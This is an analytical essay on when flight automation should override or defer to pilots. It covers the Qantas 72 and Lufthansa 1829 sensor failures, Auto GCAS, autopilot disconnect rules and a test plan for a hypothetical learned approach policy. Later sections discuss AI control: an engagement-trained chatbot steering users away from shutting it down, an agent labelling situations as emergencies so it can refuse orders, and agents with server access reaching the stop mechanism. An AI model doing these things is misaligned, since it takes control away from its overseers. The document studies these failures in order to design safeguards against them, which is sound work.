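In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. Designers can therefore decide how far the aircraft follows any input. Airbus sets hard limits. In normal operation, no movement of the sidestick will bank an A320 beyond 67 degrees, load the airframe beyond 2.5 g (two and a half times its weight) with the flaps up, or raise the angle of attack far enough to stall the wing. Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, beginning with the 777, have soft limits. If a pilot banks a 777 past 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

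Hard limits help most when a pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance. Suppose a hill appears ahead of an aircraft in level flight. A pilot who fears overstressing the airframe might pull up at 2 g, which gains about 145 feet in three seconds. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick fully back without judging how much load is safe, and the computers hold 2.5 g, which gains about 217 feet.

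The limits also guard against inattention. In July 2012, an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without the crew noticing, and its angle-of-attack protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014) records no damage.

Defenders of soft limits argue that designers can't foresee every situation in which a pilot might have a good reason to exceed them. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, writes that hard limits put the pilot in a double bind, responsible for the flight but without the authority to take every necessary action. Defenders can also point to a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost power on one engine over the Pacific in 1985. It fell 30,000 feet and suffered structural damage before the crew recovered. The recovery loaded the airframe to about 5 g, twice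 what an Airbus would have allowed. But a hard limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

Olson also blames the 1988 crash of an A320 during a demonstration flight in France on hard limits that the pilot could not override. The official French investigation instead blamed a flypast that was too low and too slow, with the engines at idle and power applied too late. The official account is more convincing, because the wing was already close to its stalling angle and a pilot free to pull harder would probably have stalled the aircraft.

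Pilots may lose authority more often because automation is hard to reprogram than because it has hard limits. In a pilot survey that Olson cites, more than 75% of the reported problems with overriding automation came from difficulty reprogramming it, not from difficulty taking manual control.

Soft and hard limits differ most when their data are false. The pilot can still override a soft limit by applying more force to the controls, but a hard limit can leave the pilot's input with no effect.

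### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet on its way from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2011), by Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, reconstructs the flight. One of the aircraft's three air data units, which supply the flight computers with speed, angle of attack and other measurements, began sending intermittent false values. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The captain flew by hand amid warnings of both a stall and excessive speed.

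Two minutes after the first false values, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but for about 1.8 seconds his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and the drop threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later, and this time the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

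The computers had a procedure for dealing with false readings:

1. They normally used the average of the angles of attack from units 1 and 2.
2. If either value moved too far from the middle value of the three, they used the last good average for the next 1.2 seconds.
3. If the discrepancy lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, they went back to current readings and treated the first of them as valid.

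A single short spike therefore had no effect. But if a second spike was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. Airbus could reproduce the first drop in simulation with a false value of 50.6 degrees from unit 1, while unit 2 correctly gave 2.3. The average was

*(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees*

which is far beyond the angle at which the wing stalls. The angle-of-attack protection responded with 4 degrees of nose-down elevator. A separate function, which offsets a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6.

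The captain regained control each time as the false value faded. He diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first drop.

The design limited the danger near the ground. Below 500 feet, the protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and by then the computers would have rejected a unit that was continuously wrong. The other function worked only above Mach 0.65 with the landing gear and flaps retracted. When Airbus simulated a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

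The crew could have prevented the first drop by switching off the air data from unit 1, but they received no message to do so. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect them to work this out in two minutes. Airbus published a procedure eight days after the accident, and regulators made it compulsory in November. On 27 December another of the airline's A330s developed the same fault. Its crew followed the procedure within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

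Airbus then rewrote the algorithm. The new version has no 1.2-second memory, and it rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its angle-of-attack data oscillates or is inconsistent. Peer review, a formal safety assessment and simulation had all missed the flaw in the early 1990s. The flaw had affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours, so the computers still met the certification requirement for an event of that severity.

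### Lufthansa 1829

The A330's designers had also considered that two of the three units might give similar wrong values at once, causing the algorithm to reject the correct unit. They judged this extremely improbable. Six years after Qantas 72, it happened on a smaller Airbus, the A321, whose computers compared their sensors in a similar way.

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829 was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the German investigator BFU, two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at about 19,500 feet, at readings near 4.5 degrees. The A321's angle-of-attack protection acts above a threshold called AlphaProt. This threshold falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and during the climb it dropped below the frozen readings.

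The co-pilot noticed a problem with the speed display, so he disengaged the autopilot. The protection would not have acted with the autopilot on until the reading was a full degree above the threshold, but with it off, any excess was enough. The reading was already 0.3 degrees above the threshold, so taking manual control triggered the protection, which lowered the nose.

The co-pilot pulled the stick back up to three-quarters of its travel, but the descent steepened to 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disengaging the autopilot, he said the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at 27,000 feet, about 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

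Lowering the nose normally reduces the angle of attack, which ends the command. A frozen sensor doesn't register the reduction, so the command continues. Pulling the stick back doesn't switch the protection off either. It selects a target between AlphaProt, with the stick released, and a higher limit called AlphaMax, with the stick fully back. To stop the nose from dropping, the pilot has to raise the target to the frozen reading. If the target rises in proportion to the stick's movement, this takes a fraction

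*s = (α_frozen − α_prot) / (α_max − α_prot)*

of the stick's full travel. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees and AlphaMax was 5.8, so *s* was 0.3/1.6, or about a fifth. As the aircraft sped up, both limits fell, and at Mach 0.79 the captain needed two-thirds of the travel to stay level. If AlphaMax had fallen below the frozen reading, *s* would have exceeded 1, and no movement of the stick would have been enough. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2015) describes this worst case, in which the dive raises the Mach number and so prolongs the command that caused it.

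The crew found no checklist for their situation, so they exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians on the ground. By this time the computers had rejected the third sensor, the only good one, because it disagreed with the other two. The crew first switched off that sensor's air data unit, which changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the readings and suggested that the other two sensors might be frozen. When the crew switched off the air data unit for one of them, the flight controls changed to *alternate law*, a backup mode without this protection. Fifty-five minutes after the descent had begun, the crew no longer had to pull on the stick.

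Comparing sensors works well only if they fail independently. Suppose each sensor freezes on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, a given pair will freeze together on one flight in 100 million. If one freeze in every hundred comes from water or ice that affects both, the rate rises to about one flight in a million.

The Flight Safety Foundation reported an earlier case from November 2008, in which two angle-of-attack sensors froze on an A320 near Perpignan, France, because water had entered them when the aircraft was rinsed three days before. The crew later slowed the aircraft at low altitude to check its stall protection. The protection relied on the frozen sensors, so it did not prevent the stall, and all seven people on board died. EASA (2012) described an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb, wrongly activating the stall protection.

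After the Lufthansa flight, regulators and Airbus made three kinds of change:

- *A procedure for crews.* Airbus told pilots in December 2014 to switch off two of the three air data units, which forces the controls into alternate law. European regulators made the procedure compulsory the next day.
- *Different sensors.* In May 2015, EASA ordered airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors, if they were of the affected types, with a model designed to cope better with heavy rain. One of the older types could stay in the standby position, so some aircraft no longer relied on three sensors of the same design.
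- *Better detection.* FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required flight-control software that was better at detecting blocked sensors on some 1,250 American aircraft. An earlier rule from the US Department of Transportation had already required an upgrade for the same purpose.

Flight International reported that Airbus also had to upgrade the A330's software a second time, because the first improved version still missed some blockages.

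### The F-16's ground collision system

The US Air Force has had more success with a system that takes control from fighter pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery at that moment, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

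The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Preventing a crash comes last, although it is the system's purpose. Under the first requirement, the system should not intervene when its data can't be trusted, even if that means missing a real emergency. The Airbus protections did not flag the false readings as unreliable and kept acting on them.

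The second requirement explains why Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In a 30-degree dive at 500 knots, an F-16 loses about 420 feet of height every second. A system that acted five seconds earlier than necessary would take over about 2,100 feet higher, which would spoil many ordinary attack runs. Because Auto GCAS waits, it intervenes only when almost no pilot who understood the situation would still be diving.

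The pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick. This barely reduces protection in the accidents the Air Force most wanted the system to prevent, because a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn can't press the switch, and one who is concentrating on a target has no reason to. The switch would be a serious weakness against a pilot who meant to crash, as the co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 did.

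The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots and their aircraft. This is better evidence than most safety systems have, because an F-16 heading for the ground with an unconscious pilot would predictably crash without intervention.

### Conditions for justified refusal

The three cases differ in what happened after the automation took control:

| | Auto GCAS | Qantas 72 | Lufthansa 1829 |
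|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted collision with the ground | High angle of attack, falsely measured | High angle of attack, falsely measured |
| Duration | Seconds | About 2 and 3 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Return of control | Automatic | Automatic, as the false value faded | Only after the crew switched off a unit |
| Sensing | Stands down if it can't trust its data | One bad unit got past the comparison | Two sensors failed together and outvoted the third |
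| Way out | A switch on the stick | A switch that no message pointed to | A switch that took most of an hour to identify |

A narrow trigger reduces how often the automation can be wrong. In the off-switch game's terms, the automation is justified in refusing the pilot only when the pilot's chance of deciding wrongly exceeds the deferral threshold, which depends on how reliable its information is. That chance probably exceeds the threshold when a pilot is seconds from the ground and still diving, but it does not when a pilot disengages the autopilot because a display looks wrong.

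Keeping the automation's action brief limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. The Qantas aircraft was out of the captain's control for less than five seconds in total, which was enough to injure 119 people. Nobody was hurt on the Lufthansa flight, but it came closer to a situation the crew could not have recovered from. Returning control automatically matters because it also limits the damage. The original MCAS paused when pilots trimmed against it, but it soon started again.

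The crew also has to be able to tell which switch overrides the automation, and to use it in time even when the aircraft is low. An aircraft descending at 4,000 feet per minute from 3,000 feet above the ground would hit the ground in 45 seconds, which is about how long the Lufthansa co-pilot took to say that his controls weren't working.

Independent sensing is the hardest condition to meet, because the fault may lie in the computer that reads the sensors. The ATSB warned in 2011 that high-energy atmospheric particles could corrupt flight electronics, although it couldn't establish whether this had happened on Qantas 72. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down without a command from its crew. Airbus found that one combination of flight-control computer and software was vulnerable to solar flares, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. Airbus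 told airlines to go back to an earlier version.

### Could a learned system meet them?

The case for saying yes is that most of these conditions concern what a system can do, not how its makers built it. Auto GCAS could protect an F-16 flown by a neural network in the same way. Engineers can put a hand-coded limit around a learned policy, cap how long the limit acts, and fit a switch that doesn't depend on the policy to work. A software agent could refuse to delete a live customer database until its user confirmed the order. A short list of commands would trigger the refusal, and the user's confirmation would override it.

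Machine learning might also improve the sensing. For about seven minutes before the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the Lufthansa sensors had given constant readings even though the aircraft was climbing and accelerating. A network trained on recordings of normal flights could plausibly have recognised this as a fault.

The case against letting automation keep the last word is stronger when the network itself decides whether to refuse. The conditions for refusing are then spread across millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read them to check that those conditions are narrow. The A330's rule for handling data spikes had only a few steps, yet its designers missed an exception in it for some 16 years. Adding more networks may not help much, because networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, as the two frozen sensors did. Observers would also struggle to tell a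 justified refusal from an ordinary failure to respond, such as when the robot arms missed a change of goal.

If an agent with a fixed objective is allowed to refuse orders in an emergency, and it scores higher by continuing its task than by obeying, it has an incentive to classify more situations as emergencies.

Each argument is right about a different part of a system. A learned component could reasonably be allowed to cancel a refusal, for example by switching off a protection whose sensors look frozen, but it should not be allowed to initiate one. If it cancelled a protection by mistake, the pilot would still be in command, though with less help. The crew would have to know immediately that the protection was off, since the crew at Perpignan were relying on one that no longer worked.

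## Designing and testing automation that defers

### What the rules require of an autopilot

After the Nagoya crash, the NTSB wanted pilots to be able to disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode by applying force to the controls. Twelve years later, the FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) moved the US rules for new designs in that direction. The rule is section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations, and eCFR's *Flight guidance system* gives its text as of June 2026.

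Both control wheels must have a quick disengagement control for the autopilot, and the thrust levers must have one for the automatic thrust. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a light and a sound distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. Designers must also assess the effects of the autopilot failing to disengage when a pilot commands it to. The autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force to the controls, a requirement that addresses the mechanism of the Nagoya accident.

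The rule also limits how far the aircraft may lurch at the handover, a disturbance called a *transient*. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause only a minor transient, which the crew can handle well within their capabilities. In rare or abnormal conditions, the transient may be significant and may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must never require exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

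The FAA's advisory circular *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with its rules. The autopilot should disengage when a pilot uses enough force to show that they mean to overpower it, but not when a pilot bumps the column while climbing into the seat. The FAA gives 25 pounds as a suitable force on some aircraft, except during approaches. It accepts higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, where an accidental disconnection would be worse.

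If a pilot pushes for a long time without reaching the threshold, the trim should not run so far against the pilot that the aircraft would pitch unacceptably once the autopilot disengages. The circular's "bark before bite" section also calls for an alert when a condition such as prolonged mistrim could make the handover rough. Such an alert would help the crew whose autopilot was silently compensating for ice on one wing.

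Pilots should be able to find the disconnect button easily without looking and press it without changing their grip. If the safety assessment calls for a backup, which cannot be a circuit breaker, designers should consider whether the backup is independent of the button and within each pilot's reach.

The override clauses name only the autopilot and automatic thrust. MCAS ran when the autopilot was off, so on a literal reading the clauses would not have covered it.

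### What regulators ask of learned components

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and followed them in June 2026 with a draft concept paper, which is guidance, not law. EASA (2026) summarised both for a conference of aviation authorities that September. EASA's framework assigns Level 1 to systems that assist people, Level 2 to systems that act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 to systems that operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Oversight includes alerts, override and recovery, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in abnormal operations.

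*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, says the human at Level 2 can override the automation at any moment. At Level 3, a remote person might intervene when alerted, or an independent system might emulate a watchful human. The second arrangement would give the veto to another machine, which would need the same scrutiny as the first. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article, a flight school's head of training says that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

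EASA told Halldale that its proposal does not permit certified systems to keep learning in operation. Developers would train a model offline and introduce each new version through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, monitor systems in service for deviations and keep traceable records.

The FAA has published principles for machine learning, but no proposals as detailed as EASA's. Under its 2024 roadmap, the FAA would use existing safety requirements, so a learned autopilot would still have to satisfy section 25.1329. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which is static, from *learning* AI, which changes in use, and wants different assurance methods for each. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the FAA's view that engineers can assure a learned system during design and validation. In the roadmap, the FAA also tells developers to treat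 AI as a tool and not to personify it. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft policies on 28 September 2026.

Freezing a network stops interruptions from becoming training data. It also keeps test results meaningful, because the network that flies is the one the engineers tested. However, a frozen network can repeat a mistake until its developers replace the network.

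### Why "off" is not a safe state

When cockpit automation stops, the aircraft is still moving at several hundred knots, so the safety of stopping depends on who or what flies it next.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at night, cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became unreliable. As a result, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the controls switched to alternate law, which lacks the usual protection against stalling.

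According to the BEA's final report (2012), the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet and stalled. Correct airspeeds returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The stall warning made the situation worse because it stopped when the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, where the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings, and it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

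The disconnection barely disturbed the flight path, so a limit on transients would not have helped. The crew had to take over within seconds, with false readings and no explanation of what had failed. The automation could instead have held the existing pitch and thrust, neither of which depends on airspeed, while the crew worked out what was wrong. That design would have needed a clear alarm, since the Eastern crew descended into the Everglades while their autopilot silently held pitch.

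Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020 for a small aircraft, keeps flying the aircraft if nobody takes over. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport by weather, fuel, distance and runway length, broadcasts its actions to controllers in a synthetic voice, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot can cancel it at any point with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

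Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, and according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, they chose to leave Autoland on because of the icing, cloud and mountains. It landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

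The synthetic voice had wrongly reported over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did little harm because either pilot could have cancelled the system by pressing one button. If the uninterruptible autopilot that Boeing patented had activated by mistake, the same two pilots would have had no way to take back control. The drawback of the button is that anyone else in the seat can press it too. A passenger who pressed it by mistake beside an unconscious pilot could leave the aircraft with nobody flying it, at least for a while.

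### An informed person and a harmless stop

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives conditions under which a person can safely rely on being able to shut a system down. Here, *H = 0* means a request to stop, *S = 0* means the system stops, and *U* is the value of the outcome to the person.

- *Obedience*: *P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1*. If somebody makes the request, the system stops, and so does any other agent it has started.
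- *Vigilance*: the person asks for a stop whenever, on the information available, carrying on is worse in expectation than stopping.
- *Caution*: *E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0*. Stopping the system does no harm on average, compared with whatever level of value the designer has set as zero.

Together these conditions guarantee that the system does no harm on average. A vigilant person asks the system to stop whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, and an obedient system does so. In every other case, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. The average outcome is therefore no worse than that of always stopping, which the caution condition requires to be zero or better.

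Requiring caution rules out automation that disobeys no one but makes disconnecting it worse than leaving it on. Suppose an autopilot has let the aircraft drift so far out of trim that disconnecting it would lose 20 points. A pilot who knows this has no reason to disconnect it, even if leaving it on would lose 19.

Air France 447 failed two of the three conditions. The automation disengaged, so obedience was not at issue, but disengaging was harmful and the crew lacked the information to respond well. Autoland does better on caution when a competent pilot presses the button than when a passenger does. Carey and Everitt accept this dependence on the person. They define control as a joint property of the system and a particular human, so a manufacturer can't establish it by examining the automation alone.

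### The disconnect and the disposition

Aircraft designers put the autopilot disconnect outside the automation, so pilots can use it whether the fault is a bad sensor, a programming error or a misguided objective. An inspector can also check it by tracing the wiring.

Alignment researchers reply that this arrangement assumes a machine that cannot reach the button or influence the person pressing it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot, trained to keep people talking, that could steer the conversation so the user never asks to stop, or open a new window after the user closes the old one. Their model separates the request, the system's decision to obey and the shutdown itself. Cutting the power bypasses the decision to obey, but it can't help if the system has persuaded the person not to do it, or if copies are running elsewhere.

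Nobody can inspect a system's disposition. Carey and Everitt define their conditions by behaviour partly so that testers won't need access to a system's internals. But a test covers only the situations the testers thought of, and a capable agent may meet others. The conditions also don't rule out all manipulation. An agent could satisfy all three, cure cancer, and use the goodwill to persuade people to give it more computing power.

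What matters is which outputs of the machine can reach the channel or the person:

| System | Can it affect the disconnect? | Can it affect the person's decision? | What its designers should rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional autopilot | No | Only by masking trouble or through its fixed displays | The disconnect, with alarms that reveal trouble early |
| Frozen guidance network that outputs pitch and bank | No, if the switch is separate | Only through how the aircraft flies | The disconnect and fixed limits, plus training for new goals |
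| Language-model agent in a restricted environment | Not while the restrictions hold | Yes, because it reports on its own work | An outside stop and independent logs, plus a tested disposition |
| Agent that administers the computers it runs on | Yes | Yes | Disposition as well as outside control, with fewer permissions if possible |

The aviation argument holds for the first two rows of the table, and the alignment argument holds for the last. The third row is the hardest to judge because useful permissions can move a system down the table. If an agent gains permission to restart servers, that permission may cover the server that handles stop orders. The operator should treat the new permission as a change to the stop mechanism and test it accordingly.

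Even a well-meaning machine needs an outside disconnect, because it can still be wrong about the facts. But a disconnect can't make the machine take a new goal, because that requires the machine to respond correctly while it keeps running.

### A learned policy for flying approaches

A hypothetical network guides an airliner from 15 miles out down to 200 feet, towards either of two parallel runways. Its inputs are the aircraft's position, speed and configuration, the wind, and the runway the pilot has selected. Several times a second it outputs a target bank angle and vertical acceleration, which conventional software turns into movements of the control surfaces. The numbers in this example are invented, except those that come from the FAA.

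The four kinds of redirection take different routes:

- *Stop.* A button on each control wheel cuts power to the clutch that connects the autopilot's motors to the controls. A switch on the panel cuts it by a separate circuit.
- *Takeover.* A force of 25 pounds on the column triggers the same disconnection. The automatic trim stops running at 5 pounds, so a gentler push can't build up a hidden load.
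- *Veto.* A button marked "no descent" sets a floor at the current altitude. Conventional software between the network and the controls removes any command that would take the aircraft below it.
- *New goal.* The pilot selects the other runway, and the network has to respond.

Only the last of these depends on what the network has learned. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are drafting a standard for machine learning in aviation, point out that engineers cannot trace a learned design directly to the functions it is meant to perform. That is a good reason to keep three of the four commands out of the network.

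The software that enforces the veto also limits the network's authority. Suppose it allows vertical accelerations of up to 0.1 g from steady flight, and the network wrongly demands the maximum downwards. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft has dropped below its intended path by

*½ × 0.1 × 32.2 × 3² ≈ 14 feet*

and is sinking about 580 feet per minute faster than it should. The pilot will lose some more height while stopping that. With an authority of 1 g, the first figure would be 145 feet, which is most of the height remaining at the end of the approach.

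Tight limits also restrict what a new goal can achieve. If the runways are 2,500 feet apart, an aircraft at 140 knots with 25 degrees of bank needs about 27 seconds to move across, not counting the time to roll into and out of each turn. In that time it gets nearly a mile closer to the runway, and it has to turn almost 50 degrees off course. That is too sharp near the ground, so hand-written software rejects any change of runway inside three miles, displays "unable", and leaves the crew to continue or go around. The network itself can't refuse, because, as concluded earlier, a learned component shouldn't initiate a refusal.

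If the network's inputs disagree or its outputs keep hitting the limits, conventional software takes over, sounds an alarm and keeps the aircraft on a steady path towards the selected runway. If nobody responds within ten seconds, the software climbs away on the airport's published missed approach and holds at a safe altitude. This follows Autoland's principle that a person or a system must always be flying the aircraft. Because an unwanted climb contributed to the crash at Nagoya, the disconnect, the 25-pound release and the trim cutoff must also work in this mode.

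### Training it to change runways

The robot experiments give the developers a specific fault to train against, in which the network reads the selected runway early in the approach and relies on the aircraft's position later. They can simulate many approaches and change the runway in half of them, at points between 15 and 3 miles out, with extra changes close to 3 miles. Each moment of the recording includes the runway selected at that moment. Some runs should switch back to the original runway, so that the network doesn't learn to treat the second selection as final.

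Training by imitation avoids the incentive that led the warehouse cart to avoid its operator. A network rewarded instead for uninterrupted approaches might learn to let small errors build up in whatever way a simulated pilot was slowest to notice.

Mathematical proof could settle some of what training leaves uncertain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex, a program that proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. A useful property to prove for the approach network would be that changing the selection from left to right moves the bank command at least five degrees to the right anywhere in a stated region outside three miles. The region would have to exclude positions where the aircraft is already turning right as hard as it is allowed to. A proof may be practical only if the network is small.

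### A test plan

The plan covers all 32 combinations of four command types, four moments and two kinds of source, genuine and false. The moments are when the aircraft is 12, 6, 4 and 1 miles from the runway, or roughly 3,800, 1,900, 1,270 and 320 feet above it on a normal glide path.

| Command | Genuine source and required result | False source and required result |
|---|---|---|
| New runway | Pilot selects it. The aircraft starts turning within 2 seconds and is steady on the new path by 500 feet. At 1 mile, "unable" appears within a second. | A data message with no valid signature asks for it. The path doesn't change, and the crew sees the message. |
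| Veto | Pilot presses "no descent". The aircraft levels off within 100 feet and the autopilot stays on. | An electrical spike lasts a fiftieth of a second. The descent continues, and the system records a fault. |
| Takeover | Pilot pulls with 30 pounds. The autopilot disengages with both warnings. | Somebody knocks the column with 10 pounds. The autopilot stays on and the trim doesn't run against the push. |
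| Stop | Pilot presses the button. The motors release within a tenth of a second, with only a minor transient. | A sleeve presses the button. The autopilot disengages anyway, and the crew notices within 2 seconds. |

Unlike other false commands, an accidental stop takes effect immediately, and the design relies on the alarm to alert the crew. Any delay long enough to filter out a sleeve brushing the control would also slow a real emergency stop. A delay is justified for a new runway, because a false target could take the aircraft into other traffic.

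Testers should report the number of genuine commands missed separately from the number of false commands accepted, because an average of the two could hide that a system obeys everything. They should also record how far the aircraft continues towards the old runway after a command to change runways, because finishing the old task first would mean landing on the wrong one.

These measures test obedience. To test caution, the test pilot waits three seconds after each disconnection before touching the controls, and must then be able to hold the aircraft level with less than 10 pounds of force. Testing vigilance requires airline crews in a simulator. The testers make the network drift towards the wrong runway on some approaches, without warning the crew, and measure how often the pilots intervene while there is still room to correct the error.

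Testing a more capable agent would also require varying whether it learns of the command in advance, because an agent that behaves differently when it expects a stop could be preparing to prevent it. The approach network has no input that would reveal a coming command, a safeguard that takes less work than testing for the difference.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability *(1 − p)^n*. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need enough trials to make that probability 5% or less:

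*n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 for every combination in the plan therefore takes 32 × 299 = 9,568 trials. Spreading 299 trials over the whole plan would leave about nine for each combination, and a system that missed one late runway change in five would pass all nine trials of that combination 13% of the time. Such a weakness is realistic, because the robot arms did well on early switches and badly on late ones.

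Requiring zero failures can reject good designs. A design that fails once in 1,000 trials, a tenth of the target rate, has a 74% chance of passing a single combination and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing all 32. The testers could instead run 1,050 trials of each combination and allow up to five failures in each. That still rules out a failure rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence, and the same design would pass all 32 combinations about 98% of the time. This plan requires 33,600 simulated approaches, which computers can run in parallel.

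Testers must set the number of trials and permitted failures before they start. Suppose they planned 299 trials with no failures allowed, but extended the test to 473 trials, the number needed if one failure is permitted from the start, whenever they saw a single failure. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 100 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Crew trials are far more expensive. If 29 crews all notice the drift in time, we can conclude only that fewer than one crew in ten would miss it.

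Trials alone can't show that a stop button meets aviation's standard for the worst failures. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 820 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day. A disconnect outside the automation makes the problem manageable because engineers can analyse its parts. If each of two circuits fails on one press in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one press in 10 billion. The frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829 show that failures may not be independent, so the two circuits should share as little as possible.

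No such calculation is available for the network, and more trials don't fully replace it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* notes that no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour across a large input space. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the operating conditions contain no safety gaps, and suggests dividing them into small blocks to check. Dividing six quantities, such as distance, speed and crosswind, into ten bands each gives a million blocks for the approach network. Adding weight and runway spacing raises that to 100 million. The binomial figures apply only to conditions like those tested, so the fixed limits around the network have to hold in all operating conditions.

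Evidence from aircraft in service accumulates slowly. If 200 aircraft each fly four approaches a day and one approach in 50 includes a runway change, the fleet makes 5,840 runway changes a year. A year without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 1,950, but only if the aircraft record every command and what followed it. The count has to start again whenever the developers update the network.
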